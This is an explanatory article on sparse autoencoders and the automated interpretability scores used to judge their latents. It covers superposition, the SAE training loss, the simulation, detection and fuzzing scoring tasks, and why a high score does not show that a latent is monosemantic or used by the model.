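# What automated interpretability scores show, and do not show, about sparse autoencoder features

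## Sparse autoencoders and the claim that their features are monosemantic

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. The parts are the units of the SAE's middle layer, which researchers call latents. An SAE may have thousands or millions of latents, but only a few are active on any given word, and many appear to stand for a single recognizable thing, such as Arabic script, DNA sequences, or the Golden Gate Bridge. A unit is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated concepts.

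Much of the evidence that latents are monosemantic comes from an automated interpretability score. One language model writes a short explanation of when a latent is active, a model then uses the explanation to predict the latent's activity on other text, and the score measures how good the predictions are. A high score does not prove that the latent is monosemantic or that it matches something the model being studied has learned.

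### Neurons with more than one meaning

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called its activation vector, which later layers use. The obvious way to find out what the numbers mean is to look at one entry of the vector, called a neuron, and see which inputs give it a high value.

A neuron sometimes responds to a single kind of input, but often it responds to several unrelated kinds. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images generated to excite the neuron show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than a shape that cats and cars share. Language models have such neurons too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023),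 a study from the AI company Anthropic, reports a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

Polysemantic neurons make it hard to trace what a network computes. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

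### Superposition

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", but the word has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three in *Toy Models of Superposition*: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They tentatively prefer the last.

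Under this hypothesis, each feature has its own direction in the space of activation vectors, and the vector for a token is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. A network can use these extra directions, but because they overlap slightly, reading off one feature also picks up traces of others, which researchers call interference. Interference is low if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because features that seldom occur together seldom interfere.

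Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case of superposition, two features in one dimension, in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and the network stores the single number f₁ − f₂. A decoder can treat a positive number as the first feature and a negative number as the second. It errs only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. At p = 0.01, that happens on one input in 10,000, and the decoder recovers about 99% of each feature's variance, compared with none at p = 0.5.

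Training also produces such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. These are toy networks with features that the researchers chose, and they call it very unclear what carries over to real networks.

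Neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues note that if two features each lie along one of two neuron axes, rotating both features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, though the features remain at right angles. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which training favours mixing. Suppose a model with one on-off neuron must predict the next token from four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different token. If the neuron is on only for feature A, the model predicts A's token correctly but otherwise has to split its prediction among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Polysemantic neurons therefore do not prove that a layer is in superposition, and an SAE trained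 on a layer where the superposition hypothesis fails will still return a full set of latents.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the hypothesis is right, the thing to look for is a large set of directions such that every activation vector is a sum of only a few of them. An SAE searches for such a set. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation vector x and computes an activation for each latent i:

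$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here w_i is a vector of weights, b_i is a number, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so that a latent is either inactive or active to some positive degree. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from these activations:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each latent contributes its own direction d_i, of length one, in proportion to its activation, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these quantities to make the following loss small on average:

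$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents and is weighted by λ. Directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty merely by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match.

The dictionary size is the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues worked mainly with a dictionary of 4,096 latents for a layer of 512 neurons, trained on 8 billion activation vectors. L0, the usual measure of sparsity, is the average number of latents active on a token. The penalty lowers L0 only indirectly and also pushes all activations towards zero, so Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues dropped the penalty in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their TopK SAEs keep the k largest activations on each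 token, set the rest to zero, and are trained on reconstruction error alone.

Some latents, called dead latents, stop activating during training and never recover. They can make up most of a dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They counted a latent as dead if it was inactive on all of 10 million tokens, and found that 2%, 35% and 65% of latents were dead, respectively. Gao and colleagues, who use the same threshold, found up to 90% dead without countermeasures, but 7% in a dictionary of 16 million latents after they changed the initialization and added a loss term for dead latents. Researchers choose the dictionary size, so an SAE with 34 million latents is not evidence that a model has 34 million features.

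The Anthropic papers call the units of an SAE "features", which implies that the units match properties the language model represents. That match needs evidence, so "latent" is a more neutral term.

### What the training loss leaves out

Neither term of the loss measures meaning. An SAE does well if it reconstructs activation vectors accurately from few latents, whatever those latents respond to. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely wide SAE activates exactly one latent per token. Such an SAE could have a latent for every possible activation vector. Its reconstructions would be perfect and as sparse as possible, but it would contain no interesting structure.

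Real dictionaries are far from that limit, but a milder form of the problem arises at ordinary sizes. Suppose two features often occur together, such as legal language and French. If each has its own latent, both latents are active on every French contract. A single latent for "French legal text" can represent the combination with only one active latent, so the pressure towards sparsity favours merging them.

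*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) examines a related effect in a toy model whose true features are known, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, the SAE mixed correlated features together, which affected every latent. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures, though many were still correct. Nobody knows the correct L0 for a real language model. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) makes the more general point that SAEs optimal in sparsity and reconstruction are routinely polysemantic.

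In practice, Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable latents, at least for a sensible choice of λ, but they too call the loss only a proxy for what they care about. An SAE that is better by the usual measures need not be more interpretable, so interpretability needs separate evidence. Shi and colleagues cite the Gated SAE, which at many points in a model needs about half as many active latents for the same quality of reconstruction. In a blinded comparison, human raters found its latents about as interpretable as those of the older design.

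### Why researchers automated the scoring

The most direct evidence is human judgement, and Bricken and colleagues wrote that they trusted no metric more. One of them rated how well text samples from different activation levels fitted a single hypothesis about a unit, without knowing whether the unit was a latent or a neuron. The work was slow, and he scored 412 activation intervals across 162 latents and neurons.

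That was in October 2023, for a dictionary of 4,096 latents. By May 2024, the same company's largest dictionary had 34 million. About 12 million of these were not dead, and a person who spent one minute on each would need more than 20 years of work without a break.

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, published in May 2023, had already described a way to automate the work, because manual inspection of neurons "doesn't scale well". It used GPT-4 to write and score an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. Most of the explanations scored poorly, as one would expect if most neurons are polysemantic, though it could also mean that GPT-4 was a poor explainer.

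In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) applied the same procedure to SAE latents because it could handle thousands of them. In the early layers of a small model, latents scored well above neurons, random directions and the components found by two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last. Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues used versions of the procedure with Anthropic's Claude models in place of GPT-4, and both found that latents scored higher than neurons. Some of these comparisons still used small samples. Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 units per method, and Templeton and colleagues compared 100 latents with 100 neurons.

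### From a score to a feature

These results support a comparison: by this measure, SAE latents are easier to explain than neurons. Bricken and colleagues state their main claim in that form, that latents are "significantly more monosemantic than neurons", and they add that some polysemanticity may be hiding in low activations. A stronger claim about individual latents is easy to slide into. It runs as follows:

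1. The explanation predicts the latent's activity on new text.
2. So the latent stands for one concept, the one that the explanation names.
3. So the model has learned that concept and uses it.

The score measures only how well an explanation predicts a latent's activations. Concluding that the latent represents a single concept also requires, at least, that the explanation name one concept and that the latent respond to little else. A high score doesn't guarantee either. Cunningham and colleagues print the explanations and scores of the first five latents in one of their dictionaries. The highest score, 0.57, belongs to a latent that GPT-4 described as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns. If that description is right, the latent is polysemantic.

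Even if a latent stands for one concept, that concept may come from the text rather than from what the model does with it. An activation vector reflects both, and an SAE trained on such vectors can pick up patterns from either. For instance, the vector contains the identity of the current token before any trained layer has acted on it. Bricken and colleagues raise this worry about their own latents, which could in theory be just correlations in the data, carried over into a different space.

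An automated score does not show whether the model uses the concept. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on a six-level scale. The lowest level is the claim that an activation vector carries some information about a feature. Higher levels include the claims that one has identified the feature's actual direction, and that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour through the proposed mechanism. The highest level is an account of the computation that correctly predicts cases it was not fitted to. The claim that a model uses a concept belongs in the upper part of the scale, where the evidence has to come from interventions on the model, and automated scoring involves none.

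An explanation of when a neuron is active can leave open what the neuron does. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word should begin with a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. "Active on full stops" explains the neuron's activity equally well in both cases, so it would get the same score.

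## How an explanation is written and scored

An automated interpretability score comes from a prediction test in which language models fill two roles. The explainer reads passages that activate a latent and writes an explanation. The judge receives the explanation and new passages with the latent's activations hidden, and predicts where the latent is active. One model can fill both roles if it makes its predictions in a fresh session, with only the explanation as information about the latent.

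Scores from different versions of this test are not interchangeable. In some versions, the judge predicts a number for every token, and in others it only answers yes or no about a whole passage. A score of 0.7 would be high on the original test, but on one popular later version a judge can score 0.7 by always answering no.

### Writing the explanation

The first step is to run the studied model and its SAE over a large sample of text and save the activations. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) used 10 million tokens in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, which describes an open-source pipeline for the whole procedure. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Google's Gemma 2 9B model, 30% activated 200 times or fewer, including the 15% of latents that never activated. This was partly because the passages were only 256 tokens long. With passages of 1,024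 tokens, the length used in training, only 5% of latents never activated. A latent that rarely activates in the sample cannot be scored, so an average score covers only the latents that the chosen text activates often enough.

Next, researchers choose passages to show the explainer. Paulo and colleagues use Meta's Llama 3.1 70B as the explainer and show it 40 activating passages of 32 tokens each. Markers surround the activating tokens, and a list after each passage gives the tokens' activation strengths. For one latent, the passages included the phrases "were forced to retreat" and "want to quickly circle back". The explainer wrote that the latent is active on prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often ones that indicate a return or reversal.

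OpenAI's original method used only the strongest examples, the top 20 out of 50,000 texts. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), reports that highly activating texts led to better explanations than random ones did. But an explanation written from the strongest examples may fit only those. Paulo and colleagues found that such explanations were concise and specific but missed much of the text that activates the latent less strongly. Sampling evenly across the activation spectrum sometimes produced explanations too broad to be useful.

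Bricken and colleagues gave the explainer, Claude 2, a more varied set of 49 passages. Ten came from the top of the activation spectrum, two from each of 12 lower intervals, and five from random text. The other ten contained the latent's top activating tokens in different contexts. These help explain a latent that is active on "the" only in writing about machine learning, because they include "the" in other kinds of writing. Claude also received eight worked examples by humans and a list of the next tokens that the latent makes most and least likely, which gave it information about the latent's effects as well as the text that activates it.

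### Simulation

In simulation, the scoring task that OpenAI devised for neurons, the judge predicts how active the unit is on each token, as a whole number on a short scale such as 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the true activations:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

Here a_t is the true activation on token t, s_t is the predicted one, and the bars stand for averages over the test set. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, even if they are all double the true values. Predictions unrelated to the activations score 0 on average. Scores can also be negative. Cunningham and colleagues report −0.11 for a latent that GPT-4 described as responding to actions performed by a subject or object.

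Besides correlation, OpenAI tried replacing the network's real activations with the predicted ones and measuring the change in its output. Atkinson and Feucht explain that this took a lot of compute, and that correlation proved a reasonable substitute.

The test text was another compromise, because a sparse unit is almost never active on random text. If a latent is active on one token in 10,000, a random sample of 640 tokens has about a 6% chance of containing any activations. OpenAI therefore reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random text, known as top-and-random scoring. Atkinson and Feucht give a second reason for the mixture: a polysemantic neuron may have no short explanation that fits all its activity, but it may have one that fits its strongest activations. However, the mixture makes the task easier. Bricken and colleagues point out that for a sparse latent, it mostly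 tests whether the judge can tell large activations from zero.

Cunningham and colleagues adapted the procedure to SAEs as follows:

1. Take a fragment of 64 tokens from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Record the latent's activation on each token, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10. Skip the latent if its activation varies within fewer than 20 of the fragments.
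2. Find the 20 fragments with the strongest activations, and give five of them to GPT-4 with the activations shown. GPT-4 writes the explanation.
3. Give GPT-3.5 the explanation, five other highly activating fragments and five random ones, with the activations hidden. GPT-3.5 predicts the activation on each token.
4. Compute the correlation over these ten fragments, or 640 tokens.

The random fragments in step 3 come only from fragments in which the latent's activation varies, so they are not a representative sample of ordinary text. GPT-3.5 is the judge because the method needs the probabilities the judge assigns to its answers, and OpenAI's public API provided these for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4.

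Bricken and colleagues wanted a test that covered the whole activation spectrum. Their judge, again Claude 2, predicts activations for 60 passages of nine tokens each, or 540 predictions in all. Six passages come from the top of the spectrum, two from each of the 12 other intervals, and ten from random text. The remaining 20 contain the top activating tokens out of context, so an explanation that names the right word but not the right setting will mislead the judge. The score is a Spearman correlation, which applies the formula above to the ranks of the values rather than the values. The score is set to zero if the judge predicts the same number everywhere, because the correlation is then undefined.

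This test set contains a far higher share of activating text than a language model normally processes. Bricken and colleagues tried to correct for that by weighting the tokens. A token from a random passage has a weight of 1. For a token from a passage sampled from one interval of the spectrum, the weight is the share of all tokens on which the latent is active, multiplied by the share of the latent's nonzero activations that fall in that interval. If a latent is active on one token in 10,000 and a tenth of its nonzero activations fall in the interval, the weight is 0.00001.

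Correcting the score by weighting is right in principle, but it puts nearly all the weight on random text, where the latent is almost never active. A judge can then do well by predicting zero nearly everywhere, and a few false alarms ruin the score. The weighted scores of many latents were close to zero. An unweighted score describes performance on an artificial mixture of text. Neither score is a good estimate of how reliable the explanation would be in ordinary use.

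### What the first scores showed

Only about one in 300 of the neurons that OpenAI examined had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and even the best explanations were less accurate than their scores suggest. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined the 0.6% of neurons that GPT-4 judged it had explained best, and treated each explanation as a prediction of when the neuron is active. The precision was 0.64, which means that the neuron was inactive in more than a third of the cases where the explanation implied it would be active.

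OpenAI had evidence that the low scores depended on the choice of unit as well as GPT-4's skill as an explainer. It started with random directions in activation space and repeatedly adjusted each one to better match the judge's predictions, writing a new explanation each time. Atkinson and Feucht report that in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL, these directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for neurons. The comparison is skewed because OpenAI adjusted the directions to raise that score, but it does show that some directions are much easier to describe than the typical neuron.

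An SAE finds its directions without any reference to explanations, which makes for a fairer test. Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model with six layers. The residual stream is the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, and here it has 512 entries. The dictionary had twice as many latents. They compared the latents with four alternatives:

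- the individual entries of the vector, which play the part of neurons;
- random directions;
- the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA), which are at right angles and capture as much of the variance as possible;
- the directions found by independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data are far from a bell curve.

ICA was the best of the alternatives and had caught up with the latents by layer 4. By the last layer, the latents' large early lead had almost disappeared. The entries of the vector scored no better than random directions. The ranking was much the same when the test used only random text, though all scores were lower.

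The decline in later layers has at least two possible causes, which are that SAEs may work less well there and that the explanations may be poor. Cunningham and colleagues note that units in later layers can be more complex and are often best described by their effect on the model's output, which their explainer was not given. They also cite OpenAI's finding that explainers sometimes miss patterns that depend on the previous or next token. If poor explanations cause the low scores, we can learn little about the latents from them.

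They also found that dictionaries with fewer latents than the activation vector has dimensions scored about as high as larger ones. Such a dictionary can't contain more features than dimensions, so it can score high without fully separating the features superposed in a layer. The small dictionaries reconstructed the activation vectors less accurately, but the score doesn't measure reconstruction.

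Bricken and colleagues added a test of the latent's effects. Claude read the explanation and judged whether the latent makes a given token more likely to come next. It does for half of the tokens in the test, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons.

OpenAI listed several limits of the method. A short explanation cannot fully describe a neuron with complicated behaviour, which may respond to many concepts or to a single concept for which people have no word. The explanation also leaves out the neuron's effects. It describes a correlation rather than the mechanism behind it, so an explanation with a high score could fail badly on text unlike the test set. The procedure also needs a great deal of computing, which mattered more once dictionaries grew to millions of latents.

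### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues used yes-or-no questions instead of predicting numbers. In their view, a good explanation should let a judge tell activating text from non-activating text. They argue that because latents are so sparse, most of the variation in a latent's activity is between zero and nonzero, and its exact strength matters less.

A short calculation bears them out. Suppose that a latent is rarely active, and that its nonzero activations have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of σ. A judge that knows where the latent is active, but nothing about how strongly, can predict μ on those tokens and zero on all others. Its simulation score will be about

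$$\rho \approx \frac{\mu}{\sqrt{\mu^2 + \sigma^2}}$$

This is 0.89 if σ is half of μ, and 0.71 if the two are equal. A judge can therefore get a high simulation score without any information about how strongly the feature activates, and most of the computation spent predicting that strength is wasted.

In detection, the judge reads a whole passage and says whether it activates the latent. In fuzzing, the passage comes with some tokens marked, and the judge says whether these are the tokens on which the latent is active. In the incorrect examples the marks are on other tokens. For either task, the score can be the balanced accuracy:

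$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{correct yes answers}}{\text{all positive examples}} + \frac{\text{correct no answers}}{\text{all negative examples}}\right)$$

Paulo and colleagues test each latent on 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples. Ten of the activating examples come from each decile of activation strength, so weak activations count as much as strong ones. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does giving the same answer every time.

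An explanation can score well on one task and badly on the other, which helps show what it leaves out. Suppose a latent is active on "the" in mathematical prose, but the explanation is only "the word 'the'". The judge will do well at fuzzing, because it can tell a marked "the" from a mark on some other word. It will do badly at detection, because most English passages contain "the" and it will label nearly all of them as activating the latent. The explanation "mathematical prose" would instead help the judge pick out the right passages but not the right tokens. Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score for this reason.

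Detection and fuzzing are much cheaper than simulation. Scoring 100,000 latents, with 100 passages each and a Llama 70B model as judge, would cost an estimated $588 with detection and $676 with fuzzing. Simulation would cost about $3,600 if the judge can predict all the tokens of a passage at once, but this requires probabilities that the providers of leading closed models do not supply. Predicting one token at a time would cost $18,700.

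Paulo and colleagues computed each score for the same 800 explanations and found that all the scores were positively correlated. Fuzzing agreed most closely with simulation, as one would expect, since both depend mainly on finding the right tokens. Detection agreed with simulation noticeably less. The researchers also asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 explanations fitted a total of 700 passages. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection, so none of the three is close to a substitute for human judgement.

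They tried a still cheaper method, embedding scoring, which has no judge at all. A small model turns the explanation and each passage into vectors, and the similarity between the vectors serves as the prediction. The score is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen activating passage is more similar to the explanation than a randomly chosen non-activating one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s^+ = s^-)$$

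Here s⁺ and s⁻ are the two similarities, and guessing again gives 0.5. Embedding scoring costs about $50 for 100,000 latents, but its correlation with the human ratings was only 0.32. Researchers can also compute an AUROC for detection and fuzzing if the judge gives a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no.

Latents also score higher than neurons with these methods. Paulo and colleagues counted only the most active neurons on each token, to make the neurons sparse too. This raised the neurons' scores, but they remained well below the latents' scores, so sparsity does not explain the whole gap.

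### The SAEBench score

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) include a small detection test in *SAEBench*, a set of eight evaluations for comparing SAEs. It takes 1,000 latents that are not dead and gives the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, 14 passages for each. Two are the latent's strongest examples. Two more come from the rest of its activating text, with a preference for strong activations. The other ten are random. As *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes it out, the score is plain accuracy:

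$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_m = y_m]$$

Each term in the sum is 1 if the judge's answer ŷ for passage m matches the correct answer y, and 0 otherwise. M is the number of passages.

Ten of the 14 passages are random, and a sparse latent is usually inactive on all ten, so a judge that always answers no usually scores 10/14, or 0.71. A judge that answers yes only to the two strongest examples scores 0.86, but its balanced accuracy is 0.75. A SAEBench score of 0.8 is therefore much less impressive than a balanced accuracy of 0.8. Changing one answer moves a latent's score by 0.07, but the benchmark reports the average over 1,000 latents, which is much steadier.

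The test takes about nine minutes per SAE. Larger dictionaries generally got higher scores, and SAEs with fewer active latents per token often did too. But Karvonen and colleagues note that automated scores often distinguish poorly between SAE designs. Designs that differ clearly in how well they keep concepts apart can get similar scores.

### Scoring well without the explanation

A score of 0.5 is the right baseline for a judge that guesses blindly, but it is too low if the test passages contain clues that don't depend on the explanation. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examined fuzzing tests for an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small, which were stored on Neuronpedia, a website that publishes latents with their explanations and scores. A rule that ignored the explanation and checked only whether the middle token of the passage was marked scored higher than the language models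 that had served as judges.

The judges may not have used this shortcut. They rarely followed the middle token in the few examples where it pointed to the wrong answer (16 for each judge). On passages without the clue, a simulation judge with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the real explanation and 0.019 with a shuffled one, so the explanations did carry information. But the shortcut still undermines the use of 0.5 as a baseline. The paper proposes a stricter one, under which a score counts as evidence about an explanation only if the judge does better on the same examples than every rule that ignores the explanation.

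Some formulas can also give high scores to flawed explanations. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) ran sanity tests on 18 metrics to check whether scores respond when a concept's labels leave out true cases or include false ones. Correlation passed. AUROC, top-and-random sampling, and recall (the share of activating examples that the explanation picks out) failed. The original simulation score therefore combines a sound formula with an unsound choice of text, while the AUROC versions of detection and fuzzing have a weakness in the formula. The paper advises against relying on any of the failed methods alone.

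### Versions in use in 2025 and 2026

According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the two dominant systems are OpenAI's simulation and Delphi, the software that Paulo and colleagues released. Many studies use Delphi's tasks with their own settings. *Group-SAE* (2024) scores 64 latents per SAE by detection and fuzzing, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as both explainer and judge. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports detection, fuzzing and simulation scores, with 50 activating examples per latent. *DECODE* (2026) collects three explanations for each latent and scores each explanation by detection, fuzzing and embedding, for a total of nine scores per latent.

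The choice of scoring task can affect a study's conclusion. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested Matryoshka SAEs, whose training pushes the most important latents to the front of the dictionary. The innermost group of latents looked much more interpretable than the outermost when scored by simulation, with a mean correlation of 0.74 compared with 0.57. Under fuzzing, scores dropped quickly after the first few latents, and the Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse overall.

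Other recent methods share the name "interpretability score" but work differently. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o reads a latent's top-activating passages and grades the latent by a rubric. No model has to predict anything, so the score does not test the description on new text. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reverses the usual test by having a language model use the explanation to write five texts that should activate the latent, along with five neutral ones. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) drops the explanation and asks a model to spot the one passage in five that does not activate the latent.

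Even among studies that use the same task, the settings have a large influence. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) concludes that such choices account for most of the variance in scores. The main ones are these:

| Choice | Settings in use | Likely influence on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Passages for the explainer | The strongest examples (OpenAI); 49 passages, mostly from across the spectrum (Bricken and colleagues); ten activating and ten random (*Group-SAE*) | The strongest examples produce narrow explanations, which fit weaker activations less well |
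| Positive examples for the judge | Five strong fragments and five random ones with some activity (Cunningham and colleagues); ten from each tenth of the activations (Paulo and colleagues); two of the strongest and two others (SAEBench) | Strong activations are easier to predict, so a test made up of them gives higher scores |
| Negative examples for the judge | Random passages (SAEBench); the latent's usual tokens in other contexts (Bricken and colleagues); marks on the wrong tokens (fuzzing) | Random text is easy to reject; if it also outnumbers the positive examples, plain accuracy is high even for a judge that always says no |
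| Explainer and judge | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 (Cunningham and colleagues); Claude 2 in both roles (Bricken and colleagues); several explainers with one judge (*DECODE*) | Smaller judges give lower scores; a model that judges its own explanations may favour them |
| Latents in the sample | 1,000 that are not dead (SAEBench); 64 at random (*Group-SAE*); 100 that pass filters for activity (*ScopeSAE*) | Filters leave out rare latents, and averages over small samples are less certain |

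## What a high score entails about a single latent

People who call a latent monosemantic usually mean several things at once. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, give the example of a latent whose activating texts are all harmful requests. Calling it the "harmful request" latent suggests four separate claims:

- Specificity: if the latent is active, the text contains a harmful request.
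- Sensitivity: if the text contains a harmful request, the latent is active.
- Singleness: "harmful request" is one concept rather than a list of unrelated ones.
- Use: later parts of the model rely on the latent as a sign of a harmful request, so changing its activation changes the output to match.

A latent can be sensitive to a concept without being specific to it, or specific without being sensitive. One that is active on every token is perfectly sensitive to every concept but specific to none. One that is active only on the word "Wednesday" is perfectly specific to days of the week but misses the other six. Activating texts alone can't show how sensitive a latent is, because they leave out the cases it misses. If a latent for harmful requests misses most of them, studying it reveals how the model handles the few it detects, but little about the rest.

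### What the scoring tasks can detect

Most automated scores are good at measuring specificity and poor at measuring sensitivity. Take a detection test in which the non-activating passages are random text, and suppose the judge is perfect, so that it answers yes exactly when a passage contains the concept in the explanation. Let C mean that the passage contains the concept and A that the latent is active in it. Specificity is P(C | A), sensitivity is P(A | C), and the judge's score is

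$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\Big(P(C \mid A) + 1 - P(C \mid \text{not } A)\Big)$$

The first term is the specificity. Low sensitivity can affect only the last term, which is tiny if the concept is rare. Suppose the concept occurs in one passage in 1,000, and the latent is active in a tenth of those passages and nowhere else. The explanation is then wrong about nine in ten of the passages that contain the concept. But only 0.09% of non-activating passages contain the concept, so the score is 0.9995.

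The sanity tests in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* showed the same weakness on real neurons. Adding false labels until a concept was twice as common halved the sensitivity, but balanced accuracy fell by more than 0.001 for only 54% of neurons, and AUROC for 59%. The F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (another name for sensitivity), fell for 99.8%. The failures are caused by rarity. For idealized neurons active on more than 10% of inputs, balanced accuracy and AUROC passed the test too. SAE latents usually activate much less often than that.

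The choice of test passages therefore matters as much as the task:

| Scoring task | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation on top-activating and random text | Tested, mainly for strong activations | Tested only if the concept happens to occur where the latent is inactive |
| Detection with random non-activating passages | Tested | Hardly tested if the concept is rare |
| Fuzzing | Tested, token by token | Tested only if a wrong mark falls on an inactive instance of the concept |
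| Any of these, with added text that contains the concept but does not activate the latent | Tested | Tested |

None of these tasks tests whether a latent represents a single concept or whether the model uses it. A judge can apply an explanation that lists several concepts as easily as one that names a single concept, and it predicts when the latent is active without any information about how the latent affects later computation.

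### A list can pass as an explanation

Suppose a latent is active equally often on two rare and unrelated concepts, recipes and tax law. An explanation that mentions only recipes accounts for half of the latent's activity, so a perfect judge will have a balanced accuracy of about 0.75. If the explanation is "recipes or tax law", the score rises to nearly 1, even though the latent is just as polysemantic as before. A low score can be a sign of polysemanticity when the explanation leaves out a concept, but that sign disappears when the explanation is more complete.

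The latent that GPT-4 linked to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names scored 0.57, the highest of the five scores that Cunningham and colleagues print. A latent with a simpler description, "parts of individual names, especially last names", scored 0.33, and one for legal terms and court cases scored 0.19. Five latents are too few to show a trend, and GPT-4's descriptions may be wrong, but the ranking shows that the score does not measure how few concepts a latent responds to. The personal names may have had little effect on the 0.57, because half of the test fragments were ones that activated the latent strongly, and by GPT-4's description those would contain the number 5.

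An explanation can also get a high score while leaving out a minor meaning of the latent. If one concept accounts for 90% of a latent's activations and the other 10% are unrelated to it, an explanation that names only the main concept will score about 0.95.

It is hard to say what counts as a list. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* gives the example of a neuron that is active on dogs and cats, which "pet" and "dog or cat" both describe perfectly. People can see what the animals have in common, and English has a word for the combination, but the score does not distinguish "pet" from "the number 5 or a personal name". *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* argues that polysemanticity depends on how the SAE's directions line up with some reference set of concepts, so it is not a property of the SAE alone. The paper's measure is zero only if each latent's direction matches the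 direction of a single concept. Computing it requires the true concept directions, which researchers know in toy models but not in real ones.

Some methods do not require a latent to have a single meaning. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) allows a latent to stand for several unrelated topics as long as the description covers them all. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) looks for the topics directly. It collects texts from several high levels of a unit's activation, turns them into vectors, sorts the vectors into k clusters, and writes a description for each cluster. But the researcher sets k in advance, and the clustering will return k groups even for a unit with one meaning, so someone still has to decide whether the k descriptions have the same meaning.

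A penalty for long explanations would discourage lists. Paulo and colleagues note that current scores don't account for length, though they think shorter explanations are generally more useful.

### An explanation can be too broad

Gao and colleagues describe a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word 'stop'" gets a high simulation score, although it wrongly predicts activity on almost every other use of the word.

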